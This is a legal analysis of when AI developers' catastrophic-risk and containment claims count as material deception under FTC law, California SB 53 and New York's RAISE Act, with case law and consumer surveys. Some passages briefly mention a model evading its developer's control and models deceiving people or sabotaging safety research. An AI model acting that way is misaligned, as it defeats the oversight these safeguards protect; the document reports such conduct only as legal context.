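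A few AI customers probably feel this way about developers they believe are gambling with human survival. But the motive depends on a fairly definite moral judgement about a particular practice. Most people think slavery is wrong, and Jewish law has detailed rules about food. Far fewer people have a moral view about whether a test machine should have internet access, though more might form one if they learned why developers isolate these machines.

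A regulator also has to separate objections to the practice from anger about the lie. Customers who learn that a developer misled them about its testing may leave because they dislike dishonesty. But the FTC asks whether consumers would have chosen differently "but for the deception", so the natural comparison is with a developer that admitted from the start that some of its test machines were online. If customers would not have minded that admission, their later anger is little evidence that the original claim was material.

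### What courts have said about such preferences

American courts have accepted that a false claim about a product's origins can injure a buyer even when the product itself is good. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Kwikset Corp. v. Super. Ct.* Kwikset sold locksets labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained screws or pins from Taiwan or were partly assembled in Mexico. The buyers did not allege that the locks were defective or overpriced, so a lower court ruled that they had lost no money and could not sue. In that court's view, the label had frustrated only their "patriotic desire to buy fully American-made products".

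The California Supreme Court reversed that decision. It reasoned that someone who buys a lock because of its label values the lock as described at more than the price, but the actual lock at less. The buyer has therefore paid more than they would have if they had known the truth, even if the two locks work equally well. The court cited Kysar for the point that processes matter to some consumers, and added its own examples: nonkosher meat may be nutritionally identical to kosher meat but is worthless to an observant Jew, and a fiancée may not want a ring that reminds her of bloodshed.

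The sceptic's argument would also have defeated the buyers' claim in Kwikset. The court gave a wish to support domestic jobs as one reason for preferring American goods, though one lockset has no noticeable effect on national employment. The court did not ask how many jobs each purchase saved. The FTC had separately investigated Kwikset's labels, and the company accepted an order restricting them, so federal enforcers were willing to act on the same sort of claim.

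But the decision concerned who may sue, and the court had to assume at that stage that the buyers' allegations were true. The court did not find that origin labels influence most people. California's legislature had already recognised the importance of "Made in U.S.A." labels by specifically banning false ones, and no comparable statute singles out claims about isolated testing. *Hill v. Roll International*, a note by the defence law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, stresses that the plaintiff still has to prove that a label matters, and that the court's remark that "labels matter" does not shift this burden to the manufacturer.

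A later California case supports that reading. In *Rubenstein v. Gap* (2017), a shopper complained that Gap used its brand names on factory-store clothes that it had never sold in its ordinary shops. The court rejected the claim, partly because the shopper had not alleged facts showing that reasonable consumers cared about the clothes' sales history. So a court may accept that buyers can care about a product's past and still want a reason to think they care about the particular fact in dispute.

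### Silence and false statements

Buyers have fared much worse in court when a company said nothing. In the Ninth Circuit's *Hodsdon v. Mars, Inc.* (2018), a customer argued that Mars should have disclosed on its labels that child and slave labour might have gone into its chocolate. He said he would not have bought the chocolate, or would have paid less, had he known. The court ruled for Mars, even though it called the practices reprehensible and noted that many consumers now consider labour conditions when they shop.

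The court assumed, without deciding, that slave labour in a supply chain is material to consumers, but the customer lost because Mars had no duty to disclose it. As the court read California law, a manufacturer has to disclose a defect that affects the product's central function, and slave labour does not affect how chocolate functions as chocolate. The court added that central function cannot depend on subjective preferences, since some people who buy chocolate are not concerned about how it was made. Materiality under Section 5 does depend on those preferences. A fact can therefore be important enough that a company may not lie about it, even if the company has no duty to disclose it.

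The First Circuit reached the same result in *Tomasella v. Nestlé USA, Inc* (2020), which concerned Nestlé, Mars and Hershey, under a Massachusetts statute that directs courts to follow the FTC's interpretation of deception. The trial judge had relied on *International Harvester*, a 1984 decision in which the FTC held that a "pure omission" is not deceptive. A pure omission is a seller's silence on a subject in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning. According to a summary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *First Circuit Affirms No Duty to Disclose Upstream Labor Abuses*, the appeals court recognised that an omission is deceptive if the seller tells a half-truth or if the circumstances make silence misleading. The FTC's example of misleading silence is a nearly new used car on sale at close to list price, since buyers may assume that nobody has used it hard.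 A chocolate wrapper creates no such assumption about farm labour. Winton (2022) describes these chocolate suits, and similar ones over seafood, as having consistently failed.

There are sensible reasons to treat silence more leniently than false statements. A false statement gives the buyer a false belief, while silence usually leaves the buyer as ignorant as before. Almost any fact would also interest some customer, and the FTC accepts that an omission can be lawful even if the information would have benefited consumers. Courts therefore need a filter, such as central function, to decide which omissions count. They need one less for false statements, because the seller has already chosen the subject. Forced disclosure also raises free-speech objections, which the chocolate companies made in *Tomasella*, although the trial judge did not have to rule on them.

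An AI developer that never mentions where it tests its models is in roughly the same position as Mars. A developer that says it tests models in isolated environments but leaves out the exceptions is closer to the car dealer in *Gutierrez v. CarMax* (2018), a case the Ninth Circuit distinguished from the chocolate case. CarMax had made statements about a car's brakes and lights without mentioning a safety recall that affected them, and a California court held that those partial statements obliged it to disclose the recall. The invented developer went further than CarMax by falsely claiming to test "only" in isolated environments.

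Under this arrangement, a careless developer can avoid liability for deception by keeping quiet. Other rules can fill part of the gap. The FTC notes that an omission can be unfair without being deceptive, and it used that theory to make sellers of home insulation disclose a standard measure of performance, because buyers had no common way to compare products. A legislature can also require disclosure, as California did for supply chains.

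### Claims that buyers cannot check

In one respect the chocolate companies had a better case for silence than an AI developer would. As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2018) points out, the Ninth Circuit did not consider Mars's omission substantially injurious, because Mars's own website had information about slave and child labour. An AI developer's customers cannot look up whether its test machines were online on a given date. Usually only the developer knows, unless an employee talks or an incident becomes public.

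This weakens a defence AI companies might otherwise base on the FTC's reluctance to bring cases over cheap, frequently bought products that are easy to evaluate. Sayyed argues that the agency should have considered this policy in its proposal on AI accuracy, since many AI services are cheap, people use them repeatedly, and outsiders constantly compare and benchmark them. Sayyed concedes that some outputs are harder to evaluate than others.

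The argument is reasonable for claims about how well a model writes or codes. A customer who finds the answers poor can cancel the next month, which discourages the developer from making false claims about quality. But a model tested on an exposed machine might get the same benchmark score as one tested in isolation. Customers would keep renewing because the product still worked, so the developer would lose no customers by lying about the testing. Either way, the policy guides which cases the FTC brings and gives a company no defence once a case has begun.

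According to Kysar, when false claims of this kind go unpunished, buyers can grow cynical and stop paying extra for any process claim, which leaves honest companies with less reason to improve or to disclose anything. Companies sometimes object that the threat of liability will discourage disclosure. Kysar replies that distrust may discourage it even more, by reducing buyers' demand for the information.

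But a developer could use the same cynicism to dispute materiality. If customers already assume that every AI company exaggerates its precautions and that nobody can check, they may ignore the claim when choosing a product, and a claim that everyone ignores is not material. A regulator could show materiality more easily if an outside auditor had vouched for the testing, because customers would then have some reason to believe the claim.

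## Claims addressed to policymakers and the public

AI developers make many of their claims about catastrophic risk in policy papers, interviews and legislative testimony, where they are not selling a product. Such a claim can still be material under Section 5 if it reaches people who buy the developer's products and is likely to affect what they do.

The FTC judges a targeted claim from the viewpoint of a reasonable member of the target group. The groups covered by this rule are mostly customers, such as children and terminally ill people, or people who choose for them, such as doctors. Even if it were applied to officials, the rule would help determine whether a claim misleads, not whether it is material. A developer might mislead a reasonable senator about where it tests its models, but the claim would be material only if it were likely to affect someone's choice of product, and a senator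 who is drafting a bill is not choosing a product.

The FTC's summary of the rule is a little broader. It covers any group that a practice "affects or is directed primarily to", so a regulator could judge the testimony from the viewpoint of customers who read about the senator's hearing in the news. The regulator would need some reason to think that the news reached those customers and mattered to them.

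Most of the relevant cases began as disputes about free speech. Governments have much more freedom to ban false commercial speech than false political speech, so judges had to decide whether a company's statement was commercial, and they did this largely by asking whether the company was trying to influence buyers. That is close to materiality but not identical, because a company can try to influence buyers with something they do not care about. (A developer could also argue that the Constitution protects what it says to legislators and voters, but that is a separate defence.)

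### Reassurance about a dangerous product

In the 1970s, members of the egg industry formed the National Commission on Egg Nutrition to counter warnings about cholesterol, which had been reducing egg consumption. It ran newspaper advertisements denying that any scientific evidence linked eggs to heart disease, although many experts relied on a large body of such evidence. In the Seventh Circuit case *National Commission on Egg Nutrition v. Federal Trade Commission* (1978), the association argued that it had only expressed opinions on an important public controversy. The court upheld most of the FTC's order against it, reasoning that the association had made a false claim about the harmlessness of eggs to persuade readers to buy them. The court did not think it mattered that a group of sellers was advertising a common product, or that the advertisements did more than propose a sale.

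The FTC went further in its own reasoning, which the court quoted. It thought publications denying a link between a food and heart disease were "clearly likely to induce the purchase of that product", even if they consisted of quotations from scientists. It added that presenting the advertisements as a public service from a body with an official-sounding name made them more misleading. An AI industry association that published false reassurances about its members' chatbots could expect a similar response.

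In 1985, the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds ran "Of Cigarettes and Science", a paid notice written like an editorial. It described a ten-year, $115 million government study of more than 12,000 men at high risk of heart disease. Half the men received treatment that reduced their smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol, but the two groups did not differ significantly in deaths from heart disease. Reynolds said the study did not prove smoking harmless, but concluded that the controversy over smoking and health "remains an open one". The FTC charged Reynolds with misrepresenting the study. An administrative law judge dismissed the complaint, calling the notice "clearly an editorial".

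In March 1988 the FTC reversed that decision and sent the case back. It said that important considerations included whether a statement promotes the speaker's sales and whether it affects, or seeks to affect, "purchasing decisions by the receivers of the information". In a footnote, it said that claims that a product is less dangerous than consumers believe "are likely to be potent selling messages". It also allowed the parties to use relevant evidence from outside the notice, which in an AI case might include emails about why a company published a safety statement. Chairman Daniel Oliver dissented, arguing that the notice was plainly a comment on a public debate and that the company's intent was irrelevant.

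The FTC never finally decided whether the notice was commercial, so the questions in the 1988 opinion are more useful than its result. According to The Scientist's *FTC Action Requires Firms To Report Research Fairly In Ads*, Reynolds settled without conceding any error and agreed not to misrepresent studies of smoking and health in future advertisements.

Insurance companies ran advertisements urging the public to support limits on jury awards. They stood to gain from lower awards, but the FTC noted that they were not trying to sell insurance. On this reasoning, a developer's paper supporting a federal licensing law would have little to do with purchasing decisions, even if the law would increase the developer's profits. A passage in the same paper about how the developer isolates its own models would be more relevant to those decisions, because a customer could use it to compare suppliers.

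Both cases are weaker authority for containment claims than for product claims. Reading that the link with heart disease is unproven gives a smoker a personal reason to keep buying cigarettes, but reading that a developer isolates its test machines gives a chatbot subscriber almost no personal reason to keep paying, as the earlier calculation showed.

### Statements about how a company behaves

The dispute over Nike's factories is a better comparison, because working conditions did not affect the shoes customers bought. From 1996, news reports alleged that workers who made Nike products in Asia suffered physical abuse, illegally low pay and exposure to toxic chemicals. Nike defended itself in press releases, letters to newspapers, and a letter to university presidents and athletic directors. It also bought full-page advertisements to publicise a favourable report it had commissioned. Marc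 Kasky, a California resident, sued Nike, alleging that it had made false statements about its factories to protect its sales.

In *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), a majority of the California Supreme Court held that Nike's statements, as Kasky described them, were commercial speech. The majority considered the speaker, the intended audience and the content of the message. It said the audience for commercial speech could include buyers, people acting for buyers, and people such as reporters and reviewers who were likely to repeat the message to buyers or influence them.

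Nike's letter to universities was clearly addressed to its own customers, since college athletic departments buy a great deal of sportswear. For the press releases and letters to editors, the court relied on Kasky's allegation that Nike also meant to reach shoppers. One of the letters to editors supported that allegation. In it, Nike's director of communications wrote that consumers "want to know they support companies with good products and practices" and encouraged shoppers to remember Nike's record during the shopping season.

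An AI developer's letter to a state governor could resemble Nike's letter to universities if the state was considering buying the developer's models and the letter described how safely the company runs its tests. If the letter only asked the governor to veto a bill, it would matter much less that state agencies buy software. The court drew a similar line between Nike's descriptions of its factories, which the state could regulate, and its opinions about globalisation, which were not commercial speech.

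The decision is less clear about statements intended mainly for officials. The court said that an advertisement aimed primarily at consumers is still commercial if the company also hopes to influence lawmakers. Testimony, however, is usually aimed primarily at officials, with buyers at most a secondary audience. The court declined to decide how to treat statements that do not fully meet its three conditions.

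The *Kasky* majority asserted, without citing a survey, that labour practices matter to "a significant segment of the buying public". The case was still at a preliminary stage. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in 2003 without ruling on the question (FIRE, *Nike, Inc., et al. v. Marc Kasky*). A regulator can cite *Kasky* to argue that a press release about a company's conduct may be addressed to buyers, but it would need separate evidence that AI buyers care about containment.

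Nike was describing what it said was already happening in its factories, but AI developers often publish goals instead. The D.C. Court of Appeals considered statements about goals in *Earth Island Institute v. The Coca-Cola Company* (2024). Earth Island, an environmental group, sued over claims on Coca-Cola's website, in a sustainability report, on Twitter and in a joint statement with other drinks companies. Some were definite targets, such as making all packaging recyclable by 2025. Others were vague, such as "Scaling sustainability solutions and partnering with others is a focus of ours." The trial court dismissed the case because the statements were aspirations, did not concern specific goods, and came from several places.

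The appeals court rejected all three reasons. First, someone who announces a goal implies that they intend to take steps that could achieve it. Coca-Cola's statement could therefore be deceptive if the company never intended to pursue its goal, but not merely because it missed the goal. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that promised in its framework to delay a dangerous model but had already decided never to do so.

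Second, the court treated the environmental effects of making and discarding a bottle as qualities of the product. It relied on the District of Columbia's unusually broad definition of goods and services, which covers economic output "at any stage". Section 5 contains no such definition. Customers also receive Coca-Cola's packaging, while some of the models a developer isolates may never go on sale.

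Third, a plaintiff could combine statements from different places if consumers were likely to see them together. The court thought it plausible that a curious consumer would find Coca-Cola's statements through "some casual Googling", but it would not allow a plaintiff to combine statements that no reasonable consumer would encounter together. A regulator could more easily combine a developer's framework with a launch page that links to it than with an answer given to a legislative committee three years earlier.

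The court accepted, for the purpose of letting the case continue, that the claims were material. Earth Island had cited a survey in which 47% of consumers said they wanted to do business with environmentally conscious retailers. The court also took companies' efforts to look environmentally friendly as a sign that even vague assurances influence people, though it conceded that consumers might dismiss such language as "vacuous corporate jargon". The survey was enough at this stage, but it would be weak evidence at trial, because people who want to support green retailers in general won't necessarily choose a different drink.

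### How close a claim is to a sale

Mintz's *FTC Warns AI Companies to Honor Privacy and Confidentiality Commitments* (2024) describes a January 2024 blog post in which FTC staff wrote that companies hosting AI models for customers must keep their commitments to them "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". FTC staff gave promotional materials, terms of service and online marketplaces as examples, and they made clear in a footnote that they were concerned about business users as well as consumers.

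The post helps a regulator less than that phrase suggests, because it is about data and confidentiality, not catastrophic risk, and it covers commitments "to customers", which would not obviously include an assurance to a legislature. It is also a staff post, so it does not bind the commissioners.

The FTC does not appear to have formally withdrawn its post on commitments, but the post's present standing is a little uncertain. In October 2025, reporters noticed that the FTC had removed several posts about AI from Lina Khan's time as chair. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* reported at least three removals, including a post on open-weights models, and Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* identified another on the risk of consumer harm.

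The table below lists at least seven kinds of places where safety claims appear, ranked roughly by their distance from a purchase. A trust portal is a website where a supplier collects security and compliance documents for its customers. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, explaining how it tested the model and what safeguards the model has.

| Where the claim appears | Usual readers | What would connect it to a purchase |
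|---|---|---|
| Sales page | People choosing a product | The page itself |
| Trust portal | Customers' security and legal staff | Records showing that a customer consulted it |
| System card | Researchers, journalists, technical customers | A link from the launch page, or use in a customer's review |
| Frontier safety framework | Regulators, researchers, some large customers | A sales document or contract that refers to it |
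| Company blog | The public | Evidence that the post promoted a product |
| Interview | The public, investors, possible recruits | Evidence that the company wanted to reach buyers, or did |
| Testimony | Legislators | Repetition to buyers by the company or the press |

This order is only a rough guide. A blog post that launches a product serves as a sales page, and an interview on a podcast for corporate technology managers may be closer to a sale than a framework is. The contents also matter, since a sales page could mention the developer's views on arms control without affecting any purchase.

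A single sentence can also move through most of these places. Suppose the invented developer's chief executive first gives a legislative committee its claim about isolated, constantly monitored testing. A newspaper quotes the sentence, and the company repeats it in a blog post and then in its framework. When the next model comes out, the system card refers to the framework and the launch page links to the system card. A bank considering the model then asks how the developer contains its systems, and a salesperson pastes the sentence into the reply.

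By that point the sentence is an express claim to a buyer who asked about the subject, and its origin as testimony no longer matters. The earlier steps are harder for a regulator to use. *Kasky* supports treating the newspaper's readers as part of the audience if the developer expected the reporter to pass its message on to buyers. The company itself put the link on the launch page, but few customers may follow it through two documents to reach the sentence.

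A claim can also become less accurate when it is repeated. The chief executive might have told the committee that some tests need internet access, and the salesperson might leave this out. The sales reply would then be false even though the testimony was true. The developer could respond that its framework still contained the full version, but the FTC says that a seller may break the law if its first contact with a buyer occurs through a deceptive practice, even if the buyer later learns the truth.

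### Laws that name no buyer

California and New York ban certain false statements about catastrophic risk even when no purchase is involved, which partly avoids the problem of connecting a safety claim to a purchase. *California SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk (Mayer Brown, 2025). Large frontier developers, those above a revenue threshold, also must not make such statements about whether they are implementing or complying with their own frameworks.

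A developer qualifies for an exception if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless developer might not qualify. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them.

The law defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than everyday usage does. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, summarises it as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis of the bill, the definition does not count a fall in share value as property damage, and it excludes risks from information already publicly available in much the same form. The analysis also lists a model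 evading its developer's control among the events that can lead to catastrophic harm. The invented claim about isolated testing could therefore fall under the ban, since isolation is a way of keeping a model under control.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed it on December 19, 2025 and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. According to Orrick (2026), the ban in the original version covered only knowing falsehoods and omissions in documents that the act required, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

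The amended ban is broader in one important respect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. The ban extends beyond required documents, so a statement in an interview could count. Large developers also may not make such statements about following their frameworks, unless, as Davis Polk notes, the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

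The amendment also reduced the penalties, though two Morrison Foerster summaries differ on the amounts. *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation. The attorney general enforces the act, and private plaintiffs cannot sue under it. Both states' laws may face federal opposition because a December 2025 executive order told agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

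These bans may lead developers to say less. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the safest course for a company is now to avoid talking about catastrophic risk in interviews and posts. This is plausible for voluntary statements, particularly vague or alarming ones that a company gains little by making. But a large developer must still publish a framework and transparency reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a developer can meet the reporting requirement through its system cards if they already contain the necessary information. A system card can therefore be both a legal disclosure and something a customer reads before buying.

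### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

An early public allegation under SB 53 concerned a coding model that developers could use immediately. OpenAI released the model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. Nolan reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The group said a model in this category required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have added them before release.

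OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said it had found no such autonomy through proxy tests and internal experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the framework did not look ambiguous.

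The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI's reply fits the good-faith exception quite well, since a company that sincerely and reasonably read its framework this way could have misstated its compliance without breaking the ban. But SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its framework, and a sincere misreading may be a weaker defence for failing to do so.

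As Nolan reports them, neither the Midas Project's complaint nor OpenAI's reply concerns what customers believed or whether they would have chosen another coding model, which is what matters most in a consumer-deception case. A programmer might reasonably care that a coding tool could behave deceptively, so this claim is more relevant to the product than a claim about isolated test machines. But a regulator would still have to find out whether programmers had heard of the safeguards and wanted them. The system card complicates this because a customer who read it at launch would have seen OpenAI's narrower version of the promise, while one who relied on the framework might not have.

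### "Materially" to whom?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both use the word "materially", but neither law's ban mentions a purchaser. The word has at least three possible readings.

A court could define "material" as consumer law does, by asking whether the statement was likely to affect buyers. That test is familiar, but it fits the statutes badly. The California Legislature wrote that it intended "to create more transparency" and that collective safety depends partly on developers taking care. A lie that misled emergency planners about a dangerous model would defeat that purpose even if every customer ignored it.

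A court could instead ask whether the statement would matter to officials or members of the public who are trying to judge the risk. American law often ties materiality to the decision-maker, such as an investor in securities cases or an agency when someone lies to the government. This reading fits the statutes better, though a court would have to decide whether the relevant reader was an expert regulator or an ordinary citizen. The two might disagree about whether it matters that a developer misstated how often it checks its monitoring logs.

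The third reading relies more on the grammar. "Materially" modifies "false or misleading", so it may mean only that the statement must be substantially wrong. The invented developer's claim of "constant" monitoring would be false, but not materially false, if its test machines went unmonitored for one minute in the year. It would be materially false if they went unmonitored for weeks. Even this reading probably requires considering the statement's audience, since it is hard to say which errors are substantial without asking what someone would use the information for.

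The choice of reading matters most for claims that are important to public safety but not to sales. Under the second or third reading, California could penalise the invented claim without any evidence about customers. The claim might then also breach consumer law, because California's unfair competition law treats a business practice that violates another statute as unfair competition, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Kasky*.

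The FTC could not take the same shortcut under Section 5. The bans in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are good evidence that legislators care about honest safety claims, but much weaker evidence that customers do. The FTC might argue that the two legislatures recognised the importance of safety claims, as California's did with "Made in U.S.A." labels. But the label law protects shoppers, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act protect people who may never buy an AI product.

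## Surveys and choice experiments with consumers

A regulator that cannot presume that a safety claim is material has to show that buyers care about it, and the most direct way to find out is to ask them. Pollsters have often asked about AI in the past two years. Many Americans say they fear a catastrophe and distrust AI companies, but pollsters have rarely asked whether these views affect which chatbot people choose.

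### Worry about AI and reasons for choosing a chatbot

Three American surveys from 2026 cover fear and distrust. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a question about human survival. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents results from the polling company Morning Consult. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey on confidence in AI companies, which also asked people who avoid chatbots why they do so. Two other surveys, *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools* by the British consumer organisation Which? and *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), asked users why they had picked a particular tool.

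| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? (paraphrased) | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Laughlin, Morning Consult | 1,048 US adults, May 2026 | Do you agree with each of 16 criticisms of US AI companies? (paraphrased) | 20% agreed that there is a real risk of their products ending human civilization |
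| Gottfried and colleagues, Pew | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | How much confidence do you have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly? | 38% not too much, 21% none |
| Gottfried and colleagues, Pew | The 2,502 of those adults who do not use chatbots | How much is each of five reasons a reason why you do not use them? | Major reasons: lack of interest 60%, privacy 54%, inaccuracy 45% |
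| Which? | 4,189 UK adults, September 2025 | Which, if any, of these reasons led you to take up each tool? (paraphrased) | Being free came first for every tool; 46% of ChatGPT users said it was well known |
| Awan and colleagues | 237 users in the main analysis, mostly from technology forums, late 2025 | How important was each of nine reasons for adopting each chatbot? (paraphrased) | ChatGPT attracted users with its interface, Claude with answer quality, Grok with its content policy |

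None of the surveys asked about both catastrophe and choosing a product. Pew gave non-users five possible reasons for not using chatbots: not knowing how to use them, lack of interest, inaccuracy, privacy and fear of being judged. Someone who avoided chatbots for fear of human extinction could only have ticked something else. The nearest item on Awan and colleagues' list was "censorship/content policy alignment", which concerns what a chatbot will talk about, not how its developer tests it. A developer therefore cannot cite these surveys as proof that customers ignore safety, because respondents had no chance to mention it.

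A regulator has the opposite problem with the polls on fear and trust, because a person can worry about AI and still have no reason to change chatbots. They may think all the developers are equally reckless, or find the product too useful to give up. Many also seem to want the government to deal with the danger. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. This fits the earlier point about shared risk, because a law would bind every developer at once.

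Trends also suggest that distrust and use can coexist. In Pew's surveys of both August 2024 and February 2026, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in AI companies. Over the same period, the share using chatbots rose from about a third to about half, although Pew changed the wording of that question slightly. According to Gallup (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39%. But total use is a poor guide to materiality, because a claim can be material even if it only moves people from one chatbot to another.

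A safety claim can influence which developer's product people buy only if they see some difference between developers. When Morning Consult asked Americans whether they trusted various AI brands to do the right thing, 73% had no opinion about Anthropic and 44% had none about OpenAI. These figures give little support to the idea that most Americans rank AI companies by their precautions, though paying customers presumably know more than the general public.

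A few surveys come closer to measuring a decision. MediaPost's *Consumers Turn To AI For Advice, Less For Management* describes a survey of about 1,000 people in Britain and the United States, conducted in early 2026 by the research company Cint. Respondents treated trust as one of the most important factors in their loyalty to a chatbot brand, but "trust" could mean confidence that the answers are right or that conversations stay private. The security company F-Secure (2026) found that 51.4% of people who did not use chatbots would still refuse to use them with a strong security guarantee. This question links a safeguard to a decision, but it does not show how many of the others would start using a chatbot. The guarantee also differs from containment, which protects everyone and not only the user.

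*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay a monthly fee for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own (odds ratio 1.52). Among people who would pay something, trust did not predict how much. The result is suggestive, but people who like the technology may be more willing both to trust it and to pay for it. The study also measured trust in AI generally, whereas a regulator needs evidence that a particular developer's claim about its testing affects sales.

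### What makes a survey reliable

Surveys can prove two elements of a deception case, the meaning of a claim and its materiality. In a copy test, people view an advertisement and report what they took it to mean, which helps establish the meaning of an implied claim. Sayyed cites *ECM BioFilms*, a 2017 decision in which a federal appeals court accepted consumer surveys as valid evidence of an implied claim. A materiality survey has to measure whether the message affects what people choose. The invented claim about isolated testing is express, so a regulator could skip the copy test and go straight to materiality.

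In either case, courts and the FTC generally expect researchers to question the right people, word the questions neutrally, and use a control group when measuring a claim's effect. A flawed survey may still count as evidence, but the other side's expert will cite the flaws to argue that it deserves little weight.

Surveys should sample people whom the claim reaches and who might buy the product. Polls of all adults are a poor substitute, since about half of American adults do not use chatbots. Attitudes also differ sharply by income and party. Morning Consult asked whether AI companies could be trusted to use AI responsibly. The share who said yes minus the share who said no was +11 points among people earning at least $100,000 and −22 points among people earning under $50,000. If a developer's subscribers are richer than the public, a poll of the whole public may exaggerate the subscribers'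 distrust. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

Even a survey of chatbot users can mislead if researchers weight it to match the wrong population. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users. When Zou weighted the answers to match the age and education of AI users, 58% used ChatGPT as their main assistant. The figure fell to 52% when Zou weighted them to match the general population. Awan and colleagues surveyed active users but recruited them mainly through Reddit and professional networks, and nearly 80% of those who gave their details used AI chat every day or almost every day. A developer would reasonably object if a regulator treated these respondents as ordinary customers.

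Question wording also affects survey results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys on Americans' general view of AI. When pollsters offered a middle answer, many people chose it, including 37% in a recent Pew survey, and fewer expressed a positive view. All five surveys still found more negative than positive views, so the direction of public opinion is fairly secure despite the uncertain percentages.

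The percentages vary much more for fears of catastrophe. The gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and Morning Consult's 20% may partly reflect timing, since Quinnipiac published its poll after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents. The questions also set very different standards. People can easily be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen even if they think it very unlikely, whereas agreeing that there is a "real risk" of civilization ending is a stronger commitment.

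A leading question would damage a materiality survey even more. Suppose researchers ask, "How important is it to you that AI companies test dangerous models in isolated environments?" Most people would probably answer "very important" because the question presents the models as dangerous and isolation as the remedy. Many may never have thought about the subject. Offering too few answers can also weaken a survey, as Kraft found.

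A control group lets researchers measure how much of the result comes from the claim. Suppose 70% of people who see a product page containing a safety claim say they would choose the product. That figure alone doesn't measure the claim's effect, because people may be choosing the product for its price. If 66% of a similar group choose the product after seeing the same page without the claim, the claim accounts for about 4 percentage points. The expert in the Doan's case used a related check, comparing beliefs that the advertising had promoted with one it had not mentioned.

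### Putting a price on a safety feature

In a choice experiment, researchers show people sets of products with different features and prices, ask them to pick one from each set, and work out from the picks how much each feature matters to them. People may say that everything is important when a survey asks them directly, but in a choice experiment they have to give up one thing to get another.

The usual analysis assigns each product a score called utility. Features that people like raise the score, and a higher price lowers it. Suppose the researchers find that audited containment, meaning an outside auditor's confirmation that the developer isolates and monitors its tests, adds 0.6 to a chatbot's utility. Suppose too that each extra dollar a month subtracts 0.05. The price rise that exactly cancels out the benefit of the feature is the buyers' willingness to pay for it:

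> 0.6 ÷ 0.05 = $12 a month

The same numbers predict how many people will choose each product. Under a logit model, which is the standard way of turning utilities into probabilities, a product's share depends on *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of its utility. If two chatbots have the same price and differ only in audited containment, the one with the feature gets this share:

> e^0.6 ÷ (e^0.6 + e^0) = 1.82 ÷ 2.82 ≈ 65%

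Without the feature, the two chatbots would split the market evenly. If the developer had invented the audit, the claim would have been responsible for a net gain of about 15 customers in every 100. This is the result a regulator would want, since those customers would have chosen differently had they known the truth. The advantage shrinks as the developer charges more for the feature:

| Extra monthly price of the chatbot with audited containment | Its share of choices |
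|---|---|
| $0 | 65% |
| $5 | 59% |
| $12 | 50% |
| $20 | 40% |

An average of $12 could mean that everyone values the feature at about $12, or that a third of buyers value it at $36 and the rest at nothing. An average of zero could combine people who want a careful developer with people who expect a careful developer's chatbot to refuse too many requests. The second group may not be small, since Awan and colleagues found that content filtering was one of the two most common frustrations among users. Researchers should use models that allow tastes to vary between people, because a claim that strongly affects a minority could still be material.

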